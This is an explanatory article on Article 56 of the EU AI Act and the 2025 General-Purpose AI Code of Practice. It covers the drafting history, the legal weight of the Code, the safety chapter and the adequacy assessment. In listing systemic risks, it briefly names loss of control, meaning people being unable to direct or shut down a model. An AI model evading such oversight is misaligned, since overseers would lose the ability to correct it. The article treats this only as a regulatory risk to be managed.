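# Article 56 of the EU AI Act: codes of practice for general-purpose AI models

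## What Article 56 provided when the Act was adopted in 2024

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its fifth chapter covers general-purpose AI models (GPAI models), which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into many different systems. The large language models behind chatbots are the usual example. Article 56, the last article of that chapter, concerns codes of practice. A code of practice is a voluntary document that sets out concrete measures. Providers may rely on a code to demonstrate that they meet their duties under the Act. A provider is the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises GPAI models, is responsible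 for getting the codes written.

### Two tiers of duties

Article 53 applies to every provider of a GPAI model. In the final text of the Act that the Council of the EU published, it contains four main obligations:

- The provider must keep technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and hand it to the AI Office or a national authority on request.
- It must give downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own AI systems, enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own obligations.
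- It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes finding and respecting the opt-outs by which rightsholders reserve their works from text and data mining.
- It must publish a summary of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, and publish its weights, architecture and usage information, are exempt from the first two duties. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary. The exemption does not apply to GPAI models with systemic risk.

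That last category, GPAI models with systemic risk, is the second tier. It covers models with high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, a count of the arithmetic done). The European Commission can also designate a model below that line. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set 10^23 FLOP as a rough test for whether a model that generates text, speech, images or video is a GPAI model at all, so the upper tier begins at a hundred times as much computation. The definition of systemic risk, given alongside *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers risks that are specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale along the value chain. Harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society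 as a whole counts.

A provider whose model meets the high-impact condition has two weeks to notify the Commission. Under Article 55, it must then evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), and assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay and provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

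### Why the duties needed a more detailed document

Many of these obligations are worded in general terms. The training summary must be "sufficiently detailed" and the cybersecurity "adequate", while evaluations must follow protocols "reflecting the state of the art". Article 55 does not specify whether a provider must defend the model's weights against a lone criminal or against a foreign intelligence service, although the costs would be very different. It also does not list the risks a provider has to look for or set a level at which a risk becomes unacceptable.

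It made sense to write the law in general terms, because any particular tests it named would soon have become outdated, and amending an EU regulation is slow. But a provider facing possible fines needs more specific standards, and so does the official who has to decide whether the provider has done enough.

The European Commission also issues guidelines. It explained in them that guidelines set out who the obligations apply to and how the Commission will interpret them, whereas codes set out specific measures that providers may take to comply. Neither guidelines nor codes bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

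### Article 56, paragraph by paragraph

Under paragraph 1, the AI Office must "encourage and facilitate" the drawing up of codes at Union level, taking international approaches into account. The paragraph does not specify who drafts the codes, and for the first one the AI Office appointed independent experts. The Act defines every reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission. The Commission therefore convenes the drafting, and it is also the only body that enforces the duties of GPAI providers.

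Paragraph 2 sets the minimum content. The AI Office and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives that advises the Commission on applying the Act, must aim to ensure that codes cover at least the obligations of Articles 53 and 55, including four issues:

- how providers keep their documentation up to date as markets and technology change;
- how much detail the training summary needs;
- what types of systemic risk exist at Union level, and where they come from;
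- how providers should assess, manage and document those risks, in proportion to their severity and probability.

The third item is the most ambitious. *Recital 116*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, says that codes should help to establish a taxonomy of systemic risks. The Act thus left part of the meaning of Article 55 to a voluntary document. The second item overlaps with Article 53, under which the AI Office supplies the template for the training summary. The Commission eventually issued that template separately from the code.

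Under paragraph 3, the AI Office may invite all GPAI providers and the relevant national authorities "to participate" in the drafting, while civil society organisations, industry, academia, downstream providers and independent experts "may support the process". This wording gives providers a more direct role than the supporting groups. That is defensible because providers will have to carry out the measures, but it is also open to the obvious complaint that companies help to write the terms of their own supervision.

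Under paragraph 4, the AI Office and the AI Board must aim for codes that set out clear objectives, contain commitments or measures to achieve them, and take due account of everyone with an interest, including the people whom the models affect. The codes should include key performance indicators (measurable signs of progress) "as appropriate". Under paragraph 5, participants should report regularly to the AI Office on what they have done and the outcomes. Both the indicators and the reporting should reflect differences in participants' size and capacity, so that a start-up does not have the same reporting burden as a large company.

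Paragraph 6, as enacted, had two parts. The first required the AI Office and the AI Board to jointly monitor whether participants were achieving a code's objectives, assess whether the code covered the obligations of Articles 53 and 55, and publish their judgment of its adequacy, known as the adequacy assessment. The second allowed the Commission to give a code "general validity" across the Union by approving it through an implementing act, a binding measure that sets uniform conditions for applying an EU law. The Commission would have needed to use the examination procedure, in which a committee of member states votes on the draft and can block it. The Act did not specify what general validity would change for a provider that had not signed. That question no longer matters in practice, because the European Parliament and Council removed the Commission's power to grant it when they replaced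 paragraph 6 in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The *Article 56* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows the old and new wording together.

Under paragraph 7, the AI Office may invite all GPAI providers to adhere to a code. A provider whose models present no systemic risk may limit its adherence to the obligations of Article 53, unless it expressly asks to join the full code. Paragraph 8 requires the AI Office to encourage, as appropriate, the review and adaptation of codes, particularly as technical standards emerge, and to help assess available standards.

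Paragraph 9 sets the deadlines. The Council's text put them at nine and twelve months after entry into force, and the version reprinted on ai-act-law.eu gives the dates. Codes had to be ready by 2 May 2025. If by 2 August 2025 no code could be finalised, or the AI Office found the code inadequate, the Commission could impose common rules by implementing act. The duties in Articles 53 and 55 also began to apply on 2 August. The legislators' schedule would have given providers three months to study a finished code before then, but the drafters finished on 10 July, which left about three weeks.

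Under Article 56, the AI Office "shall" facilitate codes of practice, monitor and assess them, and publish its assessment. It need only "aim to ensure" a result on the codes' content and on reporting, and it "may" invite participants. The article places no duty on providers. The AI Board is mentioned only in paragraphs 2, 4 and 6, which cover content, objectives and assessment, and it has no role in inviting participants or running the drafting.

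### What a code does in law

A code's legal effect comes from Article 53(4) and, for the upper tier, from Article 55(2), which has nearly identical wording. Providers may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance "until a harmonised standard is published". A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that the Commission has requested from CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, the recognised standards bodies. A provider that complies with one is presumed to conform with the obligations that the standard covers. A provider that neither adheres to an approved code nor complies with a standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

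The main difference between "demonstrate compliance" and "presumption of conformity" is who has to prove what. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on standardisation, the presumption shifts the burden onto public authorities, who must disprove conformity. Only harmonised standards carry this presumption. A code is weaker because a provider can offer its adherence as evidence, but the Commission can still conclude that the provider has breached the Act. A code therefore cannot work as a safe harbour, at least on the wording of the Act.

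In practice, signing a code brings more benefits than the Act's wording alone suggests. In its questions and answers on the first code, the European Commission promised signatories that enforcement would focus on monitoring whether they keep to the code, with less paperwork and more predictability. This is enforcement policy, which the Commission could change without an amendment to the Act.

The European Commission also says that the code imposes no obligations. This is correct, since the duties come from Articles 53 and 55 and bind providers whether or not they sign. But a provider that doesn't sign has to make its own case that its methods are adequate, without a text that the authorities have already judged to cover those duties. *Recital 117*, on ai-act-law.eu, confirms that providers may use alternative means when no code or standard is available, or when they prefer not to rely on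 one.

The word "approved" in Article 53(4) caused avoidable doubt. The sentence on alternative means refers to an "approved" code, but in the 2024 text the only approval in Article 56 was the implementing act that gave a code general validity. On a strict reading, signatories to a code that had only a favourable adequacy assessment would have been in the same position as providers that had not signed. The Commission instead treated adherence to a code "assessed as adequate" as enough. This is the more sensible reading, because it gives the adequacy assessment a purpose. The Digital Omnibus on AI left the word in place. It still appears in the European Commission's *Article 53*, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026.

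### Three routes for one provider

An imaginary company, Halden, has trained a language model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and sells access to it in the EU. Both tiers of duties apply to Halden, but this example covers only the duty to ensure adequate cybersecurity.

If Halden signs a code, it carries out the code's security measures and reports on them. Under the current code, it sends the AI Office a framework describing how it manages systemic risk and a report on the model. The AI Office mainly checks whether Halden has kept its commitments. If thieves still copy the model's weights, Halden can point to its adherence to the code, but nobody has to presume that its protection was adequate.

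If there were a harmonised standard on model security, Halden would follow its clauses instead. Under *Article 40*, on ai-act-law.eu, the presumption applies once the Official Journal of the EU publishes the standard's reference. The Commission would then have to show that Halden's protection fell short. A standard that covered only security would not help Halden with incident reporting.

Halden may also design its own security programme. It then sends the European Commission a report on how it intends to comply, one of the documents the Commission expects from providers that have not signed the code. This route could suit a company with unusual technology, or one that objects to particular measures in the code. It is also the least predictable route, because Halden learns whether its programme is adequate only when the Commission assesses it.

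| | Code of practice | Harmonised standard | Own means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the measures | Drafters in a process that the AI Office facilitates | CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, at the Commission's request | Halden |
| What Halden shows | That it carries out the code's measures | That it meets the standard | That its own programme is adequate |
| Legal weight | Evidence of compliance | Presumption of conformity, as far as the standard reaches | No weight until the Commission assesses it |
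| Who bears the burden of proof | Halden | The Commission | Halden |
| Available in late 2026 | Yes | No | Yes |

If Halden's model were smaller, trained with 10^24 FLOP and not designated by the Commission, Halden would not have the cybersecurity duty in Article 55. It could then sign a code for the Article 53 obligations alone.

### No standard yet

The middle column of the table is still hypothetical. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated on 21 October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested standards for GPAI models. Article 40 requires it to issue standardisation requests "without undue delay", although the words "as applicable" give it some discretion for GPAI models. The delay looks deliberate, because Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reported that the Commission wanted to test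 the code first. He also reported that companies might lack legal certainty until at least 2030.

That date is plausible, judging by the standards for high-risk AI systems, a separate category under the Act. The Commission requested those standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard appeared in October 2026, almost three and a half years after the request. At the same pace, if the Commission requested standards for GPAI models at the end of 2026, the first would appear in the spring of 2030.

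## The drafting of the Code and the missed deadline, September 2024 to July 2025

Harmonised standards were still years away, so the first code had to supply most of the detail the Act left out. The AI Office called for participants on 30 July 2024, two days before the Act entered into force. It also ran a public consultation on GPAI models and received more than 430 responses. According to the European Commission's web page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting on 30 September, including GPAI providers, downstream companies, trade associations, rightsholders, academics and civil society groups.

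### Who wrote it

The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, and they wrote the text. They led four working groups, on transparency and copyright, the assessment of systemic risk, technical mitigation, and governance. Nine of the thirteen were responsible for the part on safety. These nine included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the technical mitigation group, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, who chaired the governance group.

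In each round, the experts published a draft, the working groups discussed it, participants sent written comments, and the experts met GPAI providers in separate workshops. By the end, the European Commission counted over 1,400 participants, 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops.

The separate workshops caused resentment. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, concluded in April 2025 that large technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages". The Commission replied that all participants had had the same opportunity to take part, through the same channels (Kroet, 2025, *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*). The claim about channels is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own account, in which providers had dedicated workshops as well as the general meetings. A better defence is Article 56, which gives providers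 a more direct role than other groups. For the last round, the chairs also planned extra workshops for civil society and downstream industry.

### Three drafts

The experts published the first draft on 14 November 2024, about six weeks after the opening meeting. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a European Policy Centre brief by Torchio and Goodger (2025), counted six systemic risks in the draft. Participants had two weeks to comment and sent 354 written submissions.

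The second draft followed on 19 December. According to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), the experts replaced the structure of goals, measures and sub-measures with objectives, commitments and measures, and added some preliminary performance indicators. Most importantly, they split the list of risks into "systemic risks", which included nuclear risks and loss of oversight, and "additional risks for consideration", which included risks to fundamental rights and public security.

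In the third draft, of 11 March 2025, the experts cut the text to 18 commitments. Two applied to all GPAI providers and 16 only to providers of models with systemic risk (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). The experts simplified the copyright section and added a standard form for documenting a model. They kept the second group of risks but gave it a new name that sounded even more optional.

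The next public version was the final one, four months later. Experts from the working groups said the Commission had become much less transparent, and Torchio and Goodger dated this change to around the time of the third draft.

### Why 2 May passed without a code

The drafting had begun to fall behind schedule when the third draft, which the Commission had promised for the week of 17 February, came about three weeks late. Participants could comment until 30 March, which left the experts a month to finish a text that few of the parties liked.

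An AI Office official told Kroet that the Commission had missed the deadline because it had received requests to extend the consultations. On 12 May Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, said that the code would appear in July. Newman (2025), in *AI model providers to see EU code of practice in July*, gave other reasons for the delay: the Commission wanted to align the code with its guidelines on GPAI models and win the support of the major AI companies, and the US government was applying pressure. In April the US Mission to the EU had written to the Commission to object to the code, and Stieffatre, in *European Commission postpones publication of 'General-Purpose AI Code of Practice'*, reported that the Mission had called for its withdrawal. Meta's head of global policy had said in February that the company would not sign the draft as it stood.

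The official explanation is probably true but incomplete, because the late third draft accounts for only about three of the ten weeks by which the final text missed the deadline. Newman's account explains the rest better. It also fits a Euronews (2025) report that the Commission held a workshop as late as 2 July to convince companies to sign.

### What the delay changed in law

Missing the 2 May deadline had almost no legal consequence, because the Commission's power to impose common rules depended on a later deadline, 2 August. The Code was published on 10 July, which left 23 days before that deadline for the adequacy assessment.

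The delay did not postpone the providers' own duties either, although many people wanted it to. Poland raised a possible pause at a meeting of ministers on 5 June, and the Czech Republic asked for one of at least two years, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. The Commission refused, but it made its position less clear on 3 July, when a spokesperson said that the AI Board was discussing when to implement the code, "with the end of 2025 being considered". According to Reuters' *Code of practice to help firms comply with AI rules may apply* (2025), the duties would still bind providers from 2 August. If the code had started later, companies would have had to meet their obligations without the document meant to explain them.

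The Commission instead made a concession on enforcement, promising that until 2 August 2026 it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. This promise had limited value because the Commission could not fine any GPAI provider before that date. Providers had until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

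### Which risks providers must assess

Soon after the third draft, eight of the Act's negotiators wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. Five were sitting MEPs, two were former MEPs, and the eighth was Carme Artigas, who had negotiated for the Council during Spain's presidency. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* incorrectly described the signatories as seven MEPs.

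Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025), in their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, objected that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "entirely voluntary". The Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights and society as a whole, and they argued that a code could not narrow what the legislators had agreed. They thought the drafters had confused the question of whether a model is capable enough to belong in the upper tier with the question of which risks its provider must then assess.

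The argument for a shorter list relies on another part of the same definition, which limits systemic risks to those "specific to high-impact capabilities". The chairs and vice-chairs called this the core of the definition in their statement on the final text. Their statement appears in *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the chapter hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. On that reading, discriminatory bias does not automatically count as a systemic risk, since much weaker models show it too. Both sides quoted the Act accurately, and it does not settle how the two parts of the definition fit together.

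In the final text, the experts dropped the optional group of risks. Every signatory to the safety chapter must now consider risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Four named risks always count as systemic, and the signatory decides which of the other risks it finds are systemic. The negotiators secured a duty to look for risks to fundamental rights, but each provider still decides whether those risks are systemic. Torchio and Goodger therefore overstate the change when they write that the final version no longer distinguishes between systemic risks.

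Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, welcomed the provisions on fundamental rights. He also joined other MEPs in another letter complaining about last-minute removals. According to Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the MEPs objected that most providers had reportedly seen the full final draft while the Parliament had not been consulted.

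### Copyright

Rightsholders wanted strict technical rules on the use of their works in training, and providers wanted to choose their own methods. Much of the argument was about robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner tells automated crawlers which pages not to access. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament, explained that the file was not designed for reserving copyright and that rightsholders found it too limited. But rightsholders had not agreed on a replacement, which weakened their negotiating position.

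The final copyright chapter has one commitment, with five measures:

- The provider draws up a copyright policy, keeps it up to date and carries it out.
- Its crawlers collect only content that is lawfully accessible. They may not get around paywalls, and they must avoid known piracy sites.
- Its crawlers obey robots.txt and other appropriate machine-readable opt-outs.
- It takes proportionate technical steps to stop the model from producing infringing output, and forbids infringing uses in its terms.
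- It names a contact for rightsholders and handles their complaints.

Rightsholders therefore won recognition for opt-out signals other than robots.txt, although the word "appropriate" leaves room for argument over which ones count. A publisher that opts out of AI training may also worry about disappearing from search results. The Code only encourages providers that run search engines to avoid this.

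Providers won a larger point on territory. Recital 106 of the Act calls for providers to have a policy on EU copyright law wherever in the world they train their models. The first two drafts referred to this recital but the final chapter does not, as the law firm Latham & Watkins noted in *EU AI Act* (2025). The recital remains in the Act, so the question of territory is still open. Torchio and Goodger criticised the rules on collecting data for omitting sources other than web crawling, such as what users post on a provider's own platform.

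### Burden and scope

CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, argued that the final Code was still too prescriptive and went beyond the Act. Its policy manager Boniface de Champris accepted that the experts had streamlined the safety measures, but thought the provisions on copyright complaints and opt-outs had got worse. He also said companies needed more time. Benifei, by contrast, said providers had "obtained important concessions".

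There is evidence for both positions. The experts cut the safety commitments from sixteen to ten and let smaller companies report in less detail. They also removed whistleblower protection as a separate requirement, and the Code now mentions not retaliating against people who report risks to the authorities only as an example of a healthy risk culture. However, they kept external evaluation of models, even though Article 55 does not require outsiders to do the adversarial testing it mandates. This gives CCIA's position some support, although a provider that objects to the measure need not sign the Code.

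### The text of 10 July 2025

The published Code has three chapters, twelve commitments and 40 measures, most of them in the safety chapter.

| Chapter | For whom | Commitments | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | All GPAI providers, with an exemption for open-source models without systemic risk | 1 | 3 |
| Copyright | All GPAI providers | 1 | 5 |
| Safety and Security | Providers of GPAI models with systemic risk | 10 | 32 |

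Under the transparency chapter, a provider fills in the documentation form for each model and keeps its records accurate and secure. The form includes details such as the model's technical properties, training, energy use and intended uses. The provider also gives information to downstream companies and, on request, to the authorities. If a downstream company needs more information to integrate the model or meet its own duties, the provider has 14 days to supply it.

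The experts wrote the safety chapter assuming that it would concern only 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the threshold of 10^25 FLOP might soon cover hundreds of models, and urged the Commission to update it. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) also states in its objectives that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act.

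### One model under the safety chapter

Halden, the imaginary company from earlier, has signed the whole Code and is preparing a more capable model. It notifies the Commission on 1 September and plans to release the model on 1 December.

It starts with a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how the company manages systemic risk across its models. Halden must approve it within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before release, so by 29 September. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days. In the framework, Halden defines risk tiers, describes the safeguards each would require, and estimates when its models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. It also sets out who is responsible for what. Commitment 8 governs this allocation, and the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026)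 later interpreted it.

Next, Halden identifies the risks. Four are always on the list:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks:** the model could make attacks or accidents with such materials easier or more harmful.
- **Loss of control:** people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
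- **Harmful manipulation:** the model could help someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

Halden also considers other possible risks, such as discrimination, harm to public mental health and the concentration of power, and checks whether each meets the Act's definition of systemic risk. It then writes scenarios of how each identified risk might come about.

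To analyse each risk, Halden gathers outside information, tests the model, works out how the risk could lead to harm, and estimates how likely and severe that harm would be. For cyber offence, it might measure how much more novice attackers achieve with the model than without it. Independent evaluators must normally take part, but there are exceptions, such as when the model is similarly safe to one already assessed. After release, Halden must also give outside evaluators free access to the model for further study, including the version with the fewest safeguards.

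Halden then decides whether the risks are acceptable. For the four named risks, its tiers must be measurable, based on the model's capabilities, and include at least one that the model has not reached. Suppose Halden has set the limit at finding and exploiting flaws in well-defended industrial software without human help, and the new model falls just short of it in testing. Halden must allow a safety margin because its testers may have missed some of what the model can do, so it treats the limit as crossed. It cannot proceed until it has reduced the risk and reassessed it.

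The Code gives the company the most discretion in this decision. Like the Act, it sets no acceptable level of risk. Halden chooses the criteria and must justify them. The AI Office can question the justification but has no common threshold to judge it against.

To reduce the risk, Halden filters requests and answers, and at first offers the model's cyber functions only to vetted users. These safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to break them. Halden must also protect the model's weights, and the Code is far more specific about this than Article 55. At a minimum, the defences must hold against insiders and against a criminal group of roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. The minimum does not cover foreign intelligence services, although Halden must consider other attackers it can expect. The security commitment does not apply if anyone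 can already download a more capable model.

Halden's Model Report must contain its results, its reasons for going ahead, the conditions under which those reasons would fail, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office must receive the report by 1 December. If it considers Halden to be acting in good faith, it can accept a short interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. Torchio and Goodger objected that regulators may learn of dangerous capabilities too late under this timetable. The AI Office receives the framework earlier, but the framework describes Halden's procedures, not this model's test results. While the model remains among Halden's most capable, the company must normally update the report at least every six months.

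After release, Halden has to report serious incidents in which its model was directly or indirectly involved. The time limit runs from the day it learns of the model's involvement:

| Incident | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
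| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

Halden must report an incident if it reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. It then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Latham & Watkins pointed out that the criteria for reporting remain unclear. If a user dies after months of conversations with a chatbot built on the model, Halden has ten days to judge for itself whether the model "indirectly" led to the death.

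## The adequacy assessment, the signatures and the unused fallback, August 2025

The experts delivered the Code on 10 July 2025, but providers could not rely on it until the AI Office and the AI Board had judged it adequate. The Commission issued its judgment, Opinion C(2025) 5361, on 1 August, the day before providers' duties began to apply. The Board confirmed the Code in a separate assessment the same day.

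### What the Commission and the Board decided

Article 56(6) required the assessors to check whether the Code contained measures for the duties in Articles 53 and 55. They did not have to find that the measures worked, and could hardly have done so in August 2025, since no provider had yet applied the Code.

The Commission also considered whether the Code met the aims of Article 56 itself, such as clear objectives and regular reporting. It concluded that the Code "adequately covers" the obligations and "meets the aims according to Article 56", as quoted by the compliance software company Dastra.

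The Commission compared the Code's transparency chapter with Annex XI of the Act, which lists what a provider's technical documentation must contain. The first section of the annex applies to all GPAI providers, and the second adds items for models with systemic risk. The Commission considered the chapter's standard documentation form a practical tool and counted it in the Code's favour.

The Commission stressed that taking part in the Code does not replace a provider's other obligations under EU law, particularly on copyright, according to *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*, a summary by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. A signatory that respects opt-outs and answers complaints can show that it has the copyright policy Article 53 requires, but a court could still find that it infringed a publisher's rights.

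The Commission matched the safety chapter to each of the duties in Article 55. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, lists incident reporting and cybersecurity among these duties. For the duty to evaluate models, the Commission cited red-teaming (having testers attack the model as an adversary would), other adversarial tests and simulations. The chapter requires providers to use the results when deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

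The main reservation concerned key performance indicators. The experts included preliminary ones in the second draft, but the final Code has no formal indicators. CADE reports that the Commission considered the reporting commitments, especially those on systemic risk, adequate for the time being. This is legally defensible because Article 56(4) asks for indicators only "as appropriate". However, Article 56 also requires the AI Office to monitor whether signatories achieve the Code's objectives, which is harder without agreed indicators because the Office must work out for itself what counts as achieving them.

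The Code also has no commitment on the public summary of training content required by Article 53, although Article 56(2) names the summary as an issue that codes should address. Instead, the Commission provided its own template, which every provider has to use whether or not it signs the Code. The omission was not a serious obstacle to a favourable opinion, because the Act only required the AI Office to "aim to ensure" that codes covered the listed issues.

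Member states could have objected through the Board, but it reached the same conclusion as the European Commission. The Commission lists no Board meetings between 30 June and 24 October 2025, so the members must have settled their assessment outside the regular meetings, presumably in writing. They had already seen the material, because the AI Office had consulted the Board during the drafting. Still, three weeks in July was a short time for 27 governments to examine 40 measures.

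Neither judgment is permanent. The Commission can reassess the Code, and the AI Office has committed to reviewing it at least every two years, so the first review should come by the summer of 2027. New technology, new risks or experience with enforcement could prompt an earlier update. An updated text would not automatically bind existing signatories. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on signing, the AI Office would send it to them for consideration and invite them to sign again.

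### Whether the right body gave the opinion

Article 56(6) of the Act, as it then stood, required "the AI Office and the Board" to assess codes, but the opinion came from the Commission. On a literal reading, therefore, those bodies had never assessed the Code, and signatories were relying on a document with no legal basis.

An opinion that the Commission adopted counts as an assessment by the AI Office for the purposes of the Act, because under Article 3(47) references to the Office "shall be construed as references to the Commission". The AI Office has no legal personality of its own. SpringLex's *Article 56 Codes of practice* prints the Article 3(47) definition alongside the paragraph.

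Under Article 56(9), the Commission may write binding rules if "the AI Office" finds a code inadequate. Because Article 3(47) defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission, the Commission judges the code and gains the power to replace it if the judgment is unfavourable. A negative assessment by the Board alone would not be enough, because Article 56(9) mentions only the AI Office's view. Member states are protected at a later step, when they vote on the rules themselves.

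### The fallback in Article 56(9)

Article 56(9), as reproduced on euaiact.com, allows the Commission to adopt common rules if a code "cannot be finalised" by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office considers the code inadequate after assessing it. In either case, the Commission "may" act but does not have to.

Neither situation arose. The experts had finished the Code in July, and the Commission found it adequate one day before the deadline.

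To adopt common rules, the Commission would have had to use the examination procedure in Regulation 182/2011, the EU's general regulation on implementing acts. The Commission submits a draft to a committee with a representative of each member state, which votes by qualified majority. A qualified majority is at least 55% of the states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. If a qualified majority votes in favour, the Commission adopts the act. If a qualified majority votes against, the Commission cannot adopt the draft as it stands, but may amend it or take it to an appeal committee. If there is no qualified majority either way, the Commission can usually adopt the draft. The European Parliament may object that a draft exceeds the Commission's powers, but it has no veto.

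Common rules could have covered anything needed to implement Articles 53 and 55, including the four issues in Article 56(2). For example, the Commission could have set how often providers must update their documentation, or listed the types of systemic risk they must assess. It could even have made most of the experts' text compulsory.

An implementing act could have filled in the details of existing duties but not created new ones. The Code's provisions on external evaluation go further than the wording of Article 55, so a provider would have had grounds to challenge them in court if they had been included in binding rules.

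If the Commission had written the Code's minimum security standard into common rules, Halden, the imaginary company in the earlier examples, would have had to meet it and could not have proposed its own programme. Providers would also have lost their privileged place in the drafting. The prospect of common rules gave them good reason to want a code they could accept, and it gave the Commission a useful threat in early July, while it was still trying to win their support.

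The Commission could not have carried out this threat quickly, however. It could not have used the first trigger until the deadline had passed, and would then have needed time to draft the common rules and put them to a vote. Meanwhile, providers' duties would have applied with neither a code nor common rules to explain them.

### Whether the Commission can still use the fallback

If the AI Office reviewed the Code in 2027 and decided that it no longer covered the duties in Article 55, the Commission could not use the first trigger, because the experts did finalise a code in time. Whether it could use the second would depend on whether the date of 2 August 2025 limits that trigger too.

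The Commission's power under Article 56(9) to replace an inadequate code does not appear to expire on 2 August 2025. The words "If, by 2 August 2025," introduce the failure to finalise a code, while the separate condition "or if the AI Office deems it is not adequate" has no date. Paragraphs 6 and 8 support this reading. They require regular monitoring and provide for review, which would have less purpose if the Commission could find a code inadequate but could not replace it.

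A provider resisting common rules would cite Recital 117, which describes the power as available if, by the time the Regulation becomes applicable, a code "cannot be finalised or is not deemed adequate". In this version the time limit comes before both conditions and seems to apply to both. The provider could add that the fallback was meant to ensure that some detailed guidance existed when the duties began, and that this purpose ended in August 2025.

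The wider reading is better. A recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it, and this recital is also imprecise about dates, since most of the Act was due to apply in August 2026, a year after the GPAI duties. But the point is uncertain enough that the first common rules adopted on this basis would probably reach the Court of Justice.

If the narrower reading prevailed, the Commission would have few other ways to impose detailed rules. Article 41, as enacted in 2024, lets it adopt "common specifications" for GPAI obligations, also by implementing act. But it can do so only after asking the European standards bodies for a harmonised standard and failing to get a suitable one, and by late 2026 it had not asked. Until then, it could only encourage a better code and hope that providers signed.

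### What signing gives a provider

A provider joins the Code by sending the AI Office a form signed by someone with authority to bind the company. There is no deadline, and companies that only plan to develop a GPAI model may sign too. A signatory may withdraw at any time.

In return, the Commission concentrates on whether the signatory is keeping its commitments. It suggests that providers that have not signed show how they meet the Act with a gap analysis, comparing what they do with the measures in the Code. It also warns that these providers may face more requests for information and for access to their models, at any point in a model's life, because the AI Office will know less about how they work.

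The gap analysis makes the Code more influential than its voluntary status implies, because it uses the Code as the baseline even for companies that refused to sign it. Such a company may still end up explaining, measure by measure, why its own approach is as good. It can argue that a measure goes beyond the Act, and if it is right, the Commission has no power to insist on that measure.

Signatories later also set up a Signatory Taskforce, a forum chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*, a 2026 newsletter, reported that the taskforce would help providers carry out their commitments before enforcement began in August 2026. Many of the Code's terms are open to interpretation, so regular discussions with the regulator could help a company considerably.

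### Signing one chapter: xAI

A provider may sign only some chapters of the Code, but it then loses the benefit of signing for the duties covered by the chapters it leaves out. xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, signed only one of the three chapters, Safety and Security. When it announced this at the end of July 2025, it said that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation and called the copyright provisions overreach.

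The result is two kinds of supervision for the same company:

| Duty | How xAI shows compliance | What the AI Office examines |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk (Article 55) | By adhering to the safety chapter | Whether xAI keeps the chapter's ten commitments |
| Documentation and information for downstream companies (Article 53) | By its own means | Whether those means are adequate |
| Copyright policy (Article 53) | By its own means | Whether the policy is adequate |
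| Public summary of training content (Article 53) | With the Commission's template, like every other provider | Whether the summary meets the Act's requirements |

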